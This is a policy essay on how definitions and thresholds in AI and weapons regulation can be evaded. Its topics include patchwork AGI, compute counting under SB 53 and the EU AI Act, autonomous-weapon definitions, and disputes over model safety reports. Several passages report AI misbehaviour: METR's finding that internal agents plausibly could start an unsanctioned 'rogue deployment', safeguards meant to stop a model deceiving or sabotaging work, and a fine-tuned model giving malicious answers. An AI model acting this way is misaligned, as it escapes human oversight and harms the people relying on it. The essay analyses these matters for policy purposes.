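In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) credit Drexler and develop the idea further. They define AGI as AI able to do any task that people routinely do, and argue that it might first appear in a network of AI agents that are each limited but together have general ability. They call this *patchwork AGI*. Superintelligence is a higher bar, but a network could in principle reach it in the same way.

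In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The planning agent then combines the results.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a report takes three steps, and three agents each specialise in one of them. Each agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time at its own step and 20 per cent of the time at each of the others. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, an agent working alone finishes the report with probability

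0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036.

If each agent does only its own step, the probability is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Each agent would fail more than 96 per cent of the time if tested alone, but a customer who used them together would get a good report nearly three times in four, not counting errors in handing over the work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, identifies the same gap between checking each agent's safety and assuring the safety of the whole system.

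Tomašev and colleagues expect companies to move towards such networks to save money, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. Shared technical standards already help agents find one another and exchange work. The network's ability might grow slowly, or it might jump when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. That jump could happen without anyone training a larger model, so a limit on training would not prevent it.

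There might also be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems in many subjects that none of their members can solve alone, and tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can do. These groups might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

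They acknowledge that the hypothesis concerns a future network, and part of the evidence for it is now out of date. They cited research showing that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By November 2026 METR had measured public models at up to 27 hours on harder tasks, and one good model can now write the whole financial report. General ability may therefore appear in a single model first. But stronger models also make stronger teams, and whichever comes first, a ban that covered only single models would miss a team with the forbidden ability.

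### Real and nominal division

Suppose a company called Northlight uses a system called Quill to do most of its AI research, then replaces Quill with three models. One picks the experiments, another writes the code, and a third interprets the results and sends them back to the first. Northlight can truthfully say that no single model does its research. But the three models work together and can do everything Quill did, so the system has been split in name only.

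A division is real if the parts, as people hold and use them, lack the dangerous combined ability. A hospital's diagnostic program, an airline's translation system and a chip designer's layout tool might each be better than any human at its job. They are still separate tools if nobody runs them together and combining them would add little to what they can do.

Splitting a project into parts that are really separate might serve the purpose of a taboo on superintelligence. The taboo's supporters fear a machine that could overpower everyone, and if no connected system has that ability, what they fear does not exist. Similarly, a whaling company that sells its harpoons and runs whale-watching tours has not evaded the whaling moratorium. Drexler also argues that limited services could provide nearly everything people want from advanced AI. If so, a taboo that pushed developers towards such services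 would be easier to obey, which should reduce the temptation to evade it.

Drexler's proposal might satisfy supporters of the taboo who fear a machine with its own goals. It would do little to reassure those who fear what a company or government could do with extremely capable AI, since Drexler expects the services to reach a superintelligent level. The ban proposed in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would also cover a comprehensive set of such services, if "AI" can refer to a set of systems.

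The parts also have to stay separate. Drexler warns that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents, and that services which exchange work might begin to act like an agent nobody had designed. Binary chemical weapons pose a similar problem, because they keep two less poisonous chemicals apart until the shell is in flight. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them by defining chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals, the ingredients for making them and the munitions, "together or separately". This definition works because few people need to put such ingredients in artillery shells. But millions of people use language models for ordinary purposes, so a law that treated every possible component of superintelligence as superintelligence would ban most of the software industry.

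An evaluator can check more directly whether a division is real by testing the parts together and separately. In Northlight's case, the evaluator would give a research problem to the three models, connected as they are in normal use, then compare the result with what each achieves alone. The evaluator should also ask how long it would take to connect models that are now separate. If it would take only an afternoon, their separation offers little protection.

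### What compute thresholds count

A limit on training compute seems to avoid these arguments, but its drafters still have to decide what to add up. Suppose a law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains three models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. Every model is well below the limit, but the total is

3 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶,

which is above it. The company is covered if the law counts by company, and not if it counts by model.

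California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, counts the computing operations used to train each model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the law's definition of a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by giving the next version a new name.

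The same amount of computing can give different results under this rule:

| How the developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Total that counts | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Three models trained separately, 4 × 10²⁵ each | 4 × 10²⁵ for each | No |
| One model trained with 4 × 10²⁵, then modified twice with 4 × 10²⁵ each time | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| One model trained with 6 × 10²⁵, then made into three versions with 2 × 10²⁵ each | 8 × 10²⁵ for each version, on the natural reading | No |

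SB 53 combines the revenue of related companies but has no similar rule for their computing. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also covers a catastrophe that a frontier model causes together with other software, if the model materially contributed. At least one of the models must be a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover a catastrophe caused by three smaller models working together.

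The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. Each model in the table would exceed this threshold by itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the operations. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model.

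The guidelines treat changes by another company differently. As a rough test, that company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations would stay below it, while one that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ would take on a provider's duties for its changes. The threshold is a proxy for whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

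An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed number for such changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced another covered model. A fixed number is easier to apply, but the same change takes more computing on a larger model, which is the reason the European Commission gives for using a fraction.

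The European guidelines also say which operations belong in the total. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one.

When a developer merges several models by combining their internal numbers, the operations used to train all of them count toward the merged model's total. Merging three models of 4 × 10²⁴ operations each makes one model of at least 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the European line. If the three models only exchange messages, each counts separately and stays below the line, though this arrangement could be more capable than the merged model, as in the example of the financial report. The distinction is easy to administer because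 merging produces a new model at a definite time, while connections between models can change every hour.

The Commission can designate even a model below its threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This would cover a small model that turned out to be unexpectedly strong, but the Commission would still be judging one model at a time.

Adding up training operations by company would cover the three connected models, but also many harmless businesses. A firm that had trained 30 unrelated models for weather, speech and maps, at 4 × 10²⁴ operations each, would reach a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Adding up the operations of all models that work together would be worse, since a travel website that used models from three large suppliers might exceed the limit without having trained anything.

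A better rule would add up the computing operations used to make all the models that one company controls and uses together, and treat a high total as a reason to test them together. The total shouldn't decide the matter alone, because it doesn't measure what the models can do together. Three near-copies of one model may be little better than one, while three specialists may be far better. California could consider this rule when it reviews SB 53's definitions, which the law requires a state department to do every year, starting by January 2027. The department must take into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

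For now, a company that stays below either threshold avoids some reporting and safety work. Staying below the threshold would matter far more under a ban with prison terms, so a counting rule that works well enough for transparency could fail badly.

### "Research automation"

"Recursive self-improvement" sounds alarming, so a company facing a ban on it would probably prefer to talk about "research automation". Using that phrase would not by itself be evidence of bad faith. Drexler wrote about "R&D automation" in 2019, seven years before Representative Casar proposed a ban, and Sam Altman said openly in October 2025 that OpenAI hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

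Drexler also meant something different by the phrase. He described improvement across a whole research process, with many tools doing separate tasks, rather than one machine rewriting itself. He thought this would be easier to control, because people can inspect the tasks and test the products before release. But he also called this milder-sounding process the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development faster and faster.

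The word "self" creates a legal problem too. Suppose Quill designs a better model called Wren, and Wren designs a better one called Finch. None of the three has improved itself, so a court that took "self-improvement" literally might find nothing illegal, even though supporters of the ban are worried about exactly this process. A statute could prevent this by stating that the ban applies even when the designer and the product are different systems. The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids the problem, because one of its precursor traits is the ability to automate AI research.

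"Research automation" is also vague about what is being researched. The term covers both a robot that moves samples around a cancer laboratory and a model that designs its own successor. The Waterloo experiments on pleasant and unpleasant wording suggest that people would judge designing a successor more kindly if it were called "research automation", though less so once they had read a description of the work. A regulator could ask for that description, including how much of the work AI did on the company's next model and which decisions people made.

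## How have definitions been used where an AI label brings duties?

None of the proposed bans on superintelligence has become law, so nobody has had to evade one. But other AI labels already have consequences. Governments have argued since 2014 about which machines count as *lethal autonomous weapons*, roughly weapons that choose and attack their own targets, because some governments want a treaty against them. AI companies have promised safety reports for "frontier" models but not for others. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in which billions of dollars depended on when OpenAI achieved "AGI".

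### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, an Israeli drone, flies over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Enemark explains in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that it needs no link to an operator while it searches, although it cannot fly beyond set boundaries or past a time limit. Governments' definitions differ on whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

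The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes systems that a person supervises and can override. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but this changed little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

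For about a decade, Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Neither the Harpy nor any other weapon in service at the time had that kind of understanding.

China gave the UN talks a list of five characteristics in April 2018. According to Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they were:

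- lethality
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task
- "impossibility for termination", so that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills whatever the conditions and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the list and proposed a ban on systems with all five.

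| Existing weapon | US directive | Former UK definition | China's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: it seeks only radars and does not learn |
| Naval gun that shoots down missiles by itself while a crew watches | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Not autonomous | Outside: the crew can switch it off |
| Homing missile fired at a tank that a soldier chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: a person picked the target |
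| Anti-personnel mine | Outside: the directive excludes mines | Not autonomous | Outside: it does not learn |

Mines come closest to meeting China's definition. They kill without further human control, most types can't be switched off, and soldiers and children alike can trigger them. They fall outside the definition only because they don't learn.

### Why the definitions differ so much

The American definition is broad partly because the label leads to a review rather than a ban. Senior officials must review a labelled weapon before development and again before troops receive it. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy has never contained the often-cited requirement for a human "in the loop".

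The US Department of Defense has instead narrowed the list of weapons that need the review, through exemptions that anyone can read and dispute in a public directive. The older text exempted supervised systems that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. The 2023 revision added systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they aim only at equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

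The boundary with semi-autonomous weapons is less clear. These weapons may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and Just Security finds it uncertain how the Pentagon interprets that phrase. Suppose an officer selects "the tanks in that valley" as a group, and a drone then selects and destroys each tank in it. A commander in a hurry could skip the review by defining the group very loosely. There is no sign that the drafters left this gap on purpose, and on the whole the American definition is honest.

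Britain's definition is harder to judge. Ministers used it to assure Parliament that the country had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the British campaign group Article 36, objected that this could sound progressive without limiting how much autonomy Britain gave its weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the ministry had borrowed a sense of "autonomous" related to free will, whereas roboticists mean a robot that has sensors and is controlled by a computer program. In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with other countries' and asked the government to change it within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*.

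The ministry explained that engineers may call even a simple mechanical device "autonomous", while in ethics and law the word implies agency, which no machine had or would have in the foreseeable future. This explanation is reasonable, and the timing supports it. The definition dates from British military doctrine of 2011, two years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched. The ministry also published the definition and did not apply a different one to its rivals. But ministers kept giving the same assurance after Parliament had told them that most listeners would misunderstand it. The published record is not enough to determine whether they meant to mislead.

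In 2022 the government dropped the definition and said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons* says the phrase could mean almost anything. Another Lords committee then proposed a definition close to the American one, and the government refused to adopt any. Its reason, given in UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), was that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also feared that a ban might cover a system merely because it could act autonomously, even if its operators never allowed it to.

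Refusing to define a word is not definitional evasion, because the government no longer claims to fall outside a category. But it leaves Parliament with nothing to check a new weapon against. The old definition may also have protected the government less than it seemed to, because a definition that requires a future capability excludes weapons only until that capability exists. In 2018 a machine that understood a commander's general intent was science fiction. Language models can now turn a vague instruction into a detailed plan, and a lawyer could argue that a drone running one meets the test.

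China's list looks most like evasion. On 13 April 2018, its diplomats told the UN that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A Chinese military dictionary had already given a broader definition in 2011, describing an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition fits the Harpy quite well.

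In its 2022 paper, China argues for a narrow ban on the grounds that much of the technology also has civilian uses, that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone harms nobody, and that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. These are fair arguments against a broad ban, but they don't explain why a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off. Kania thought the Chinese military especially unlikely to want one, because it prizes central control. The proposed ban would therefore restrict China very little, while putting pressure on democracies whose voters care about killer robots. China stated its list openly and applied it to everyone, which counts in its favour. But the proposal fails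 the test that the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whaling, because the ban's design does not fit its stated humanitarian aim.

### What the UN talks settled

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the protocol on incendiary weapons. In April 2018, delegations could not agree on whether they were discussing existing weapons, according to a United Nations record of the session. They did not adopt a description by consensus until 4 September 2026.

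The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by the operator. The Harpy would probably qualify, since it can kill a radar's crew. The description does not include learning, indiscriminate effect or the lack of an off switch as criteria, and China did not block it.

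Part of the wording affects whether splitting a weapon into separate parts would escape the definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, under this old wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon. The chair of the talks said that the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever gun is nearest may fire, with the roles changing from hour to hour. The September text can treat such a network as one weapon, so an army could not escape the definition by putting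 the camera, the computer and the gun on three separate vehicles. The text might also count equipment that nobody regards as a weapon as part of one, and states might then have to give that equipment a legal review.

States could accept a broad description because it bans little by itself. The text prohibits using these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in August not to weaken the description, but criticized the draft for not banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. It also wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a machine could strike it at the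 wrong time.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the text incomplete but good enough to begin negotiating a treaty. The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention requires consensus, however, and its members could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). So no treaty uses the agreed description of autonomous weapons. If negotiations ever start, governments will have a new reason to reopen the wording, because it will then determine what they have to give up.

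### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and five other companies promised the White House they would publish safety reports on significant new models. The promise covered models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 listed as an example of that frontier. These reports, usually called *system cards* or *model cards*, describe what a model can do, what dangers the developer tested for and what the tests found.

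OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. But by OpenAI's figures, it solved 54.6 per cent of the problems in a standard test of software repair, against 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's main general model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main tool for describing its safety testing.

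OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with people and was not more intelligent than o3. He also said it did about as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests. OpenAI had released o3, with a system card, two days after it first released GPT-4.1. It put some of its safety results on a new web page in May.

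The 2023 promise supports either side, depending on how "current" is read. If the frontier is fixed at GPT-4, GPT-4.1 was clearly above it and needed a report. If "current" means current on the day of release, GPT-4.1 was behind the best models and didn't need one. The second reading is more natural, but it would oddly allow a company to release ten models in a row, each slightly weaker than the best one on the market and much stronger than anything from 2023, without owing the public a report on any of them.

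OpenAI had not previously limited system cards to "frontier" models. In February 2025 it published one for GPT-4.5, even though the first version of the card said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI soon removed that sentence. A model behind the frontier can still have new problems. In April 2025 the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same training.

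OpenAI explained what it meant by "frontier" only after it had skipped the card, which counts against it. But it explained this publicly, and its factual claim was true, because o3 was the stronger model and did get a report. The promise was badly drafted, and its ambiguity was honest. OpenAI chose the reading that saved it work, which is a fair reason to criticize its priorities but isn't evidence of bad faith.

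### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model. It went straight to the top of LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, so Google could not plausibly have said that it was behind the frontier. Instead, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said that Google made experimental releases in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model before the full launch. She added that Google had already done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

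By then the release was no longer very limited. On 29 March, four days after the launch, Google had begun offering the model to all users of the free Gemini app. In early April it started selling access to developers under the label "preview". Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and outside experts complained that it contained little information about dangerous capabilities. Google did not declare the model generally available until June.

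That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

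It makes sense to let companies run small trials before they finish the paperwork, because a model used by 200 invited testers may change before anyone else sees it, and a report on it would soon be out of date. But although Google's stated purpose was a limited release, millions of people could use the model. Any danger that a safety report might have revealed was present from the first day, regardless of the model's label.

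Google had also made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available without a model card, so its staff may just have been releasing models faster than they could document them. If so, "experimental" was an excuse that somebody found afterwards rather than a plan to avoid reporting. Although the excuse worked for only three weeks, it was still mild evasion, because Google used it to postpone a duty it had already triggered.

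### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

By 2026 some of these promises had legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each company writes most of the rules itself, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

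OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a level for models that could remove major obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI said it had no definite proof that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said the framework required safeguards for any model at that level to keep the model itself from deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

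OpenAI said in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

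The interpretation makes some sense. A model that can find a flaw in a program but loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to run a secret campaign against its owner. OpenAI also published its interpretation alongside the model, where critics could attack it. It had chosen the "High" label when it was unsure, and so took on duties it might have avoided.

The timing is much worse, because the public learned of the narrower reading only when the model came out. OpenAI could have amended the framework first, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The launch announcement was also awkward for OpenAI's case, because it said that the model could take on long-running tasks and had been "instrumental in creating itself". The company was describing the model as highly independent to customers and as not very independent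 to regulators. Both descriptions can be true, since a task that runs for hours while a programmer checks on it occasionally is not the same as an unsupervised cyberattack.

The public evidence doesn't show whether this was evasion, though internal drafts could. If OpenAI's staff read the rule narrowly when they wrote it, the company just drafted it badly. If they came up with the narrow reading in January, with a model ready to ship, it looks like Bybee's treatment of "severe pain" on a much smaller scale. SB 53 makes such disputes likely because the company writes the text it must obey. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

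### The AGI clause

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached a reward to the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology and a share of its revenue. OpenAI's founders did not want a single company to own a technology that might transform the world, so the technology rights covered only what OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

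Siegler, in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, quotes the journalist Steven Levy on how the clause worked in 2025. OpenAI's board would first decide that a new model was AGI, and Microsoft could object only by suing. The board would then have to determine that the model was "sufficient AGI", meaning that it could generate enough profit, upwards of $100 billion, to reward Microsoft and the other investors. OpenAI had to show that the model would earn this money, but did not need to have earned it already. The second finding also required Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold.

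The sums were large even before anyone counted the value of the technology. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 per cent. On $13 billion, roughly what OpenAI expected to take in during 2025, that comes to

0.20 × $13 billion = $2.6 billion a year,

and OpenAI's revenue was growing fast. OpenAI therefore had a reason to find AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason never to find it. Sam Altman hinted during this period that AGI was close, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Both men may have believed what they said, but neither was a neutral judge. Altman had admitted to Levy in 2023 that the standards were vague, and said that this gave OpenAI's board a lot of control.

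The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. In July 2025, Siegler suggested that this was why Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had begun talking about "humanist superintelligence", since a new name might let the company work on the most advanced models without breaking the contract. The suspicion is reasonable, but Siegler offers no evidence beyond the timing, and Suleyman didn't announce his superintelligence team until November, after the restriction had ended.

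It was dropped because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a more ordinary company that could raise money from investors. Under a new agreement the two announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and could pursue AGI itself. Verification by the panel would still end the revenue share and could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

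A panel prevents one party from judging its own case, but it cannot make a vague definition precise. Its members would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work" and whether a machine that can't repair a roof outperforms humans at it. The announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would use. The agreement helped at least as much by lowering the stakes of the panel's decision, since Microsoft no longer risked losing the models themselves.

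There is little sign that either company acted in bad faith. Both knew the term was vague when they signed, both had good lawyers, and they argued about it openly. In April 2026 they changed the deal again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes, so neither company gains or loses that money by calling a model AGI.

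## What would outsiders stop learning about AI capabilities?

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, outsiders lost a report on a single model. A taboo on superintelligence could deprive them of much more information, because every developer near the forbidden level would have a reason to hide how capable its best system was. No such taboo exists yet, so nobody has seen this happen. Outsiders already know less than they would like, mostly for commercial and technical reasons, and any secrecy caused by a taboo would add to that.

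### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and selling their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

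The average fell partly because the test got harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the questions and set a higher standard for several others. It also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some developers stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ operations, but gave no figure in 2025.

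Companies disclose less about training compute than about most other subjects, which is a problem for laws that apply only above a certain number of training operations. They are more willing to publish test scores, but none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from ability rather than from having seen the questions before.

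Companies have rivals who would like to know how they train their models, and some face copyright lawsuits over their training data. Both are reasons to withhold information, so none of this shows that companies are avoiding a stigma.

### Models the public has not seen

Developers usually use a new model internally before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. It was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

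AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. All four companies let METR publish this unflattering conclusion.

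A second study that autumn was less open. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff between August and October. METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. It could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

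Even this partial disclosure changed what outsiders believed. The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project follow AI for a living, and they too had been missing something important. They were predicting when AI could replace the best human AI researchers, and the most bullish of them had given even odds of its happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

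A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy affected how the company reported its progress. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) sets out this definition and thinks the company has already met it. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two. It added that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

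The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold itself and faced no prison terms for crossing it. A company that did face prison terms would have a much stronger reason to report only which side of the threshold it was on.

### Why honest measurement is getting harder

Outsiders would have trouble learning what AI can do even if companies published everything. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

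METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes about half the time. Task length is the number of hours the work takes a skilled human. The method requires tasks that the best models often fail. In March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval was so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model often failed.

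METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive because people have to do them too. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and two people to attempt every one. That takes

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost at upwards of a million dollars before anyone has paid for writing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the new tasks will soon be too easy as well.

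Some abilities are hard to score even with a large budget. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Test designs are hard to score because a person has to read and assess each one, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs.

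Outsiders know the speed of AI progress fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Current capability is therefore less certain than the speed of progress, which is a problem for anyone drafting a ban, because a legal threshold depends on current capability.

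### How a taboo could make developers quieter

A taboo could reduce what outsiders learn about AI capabilities in at least five ways. Companies already keep some models internal and publish figures that outsiders can't compare. The claim that a taboo would make them do so more often is an inference from their incentives, as are all the claims below about avoided tests, product reports and missing names.

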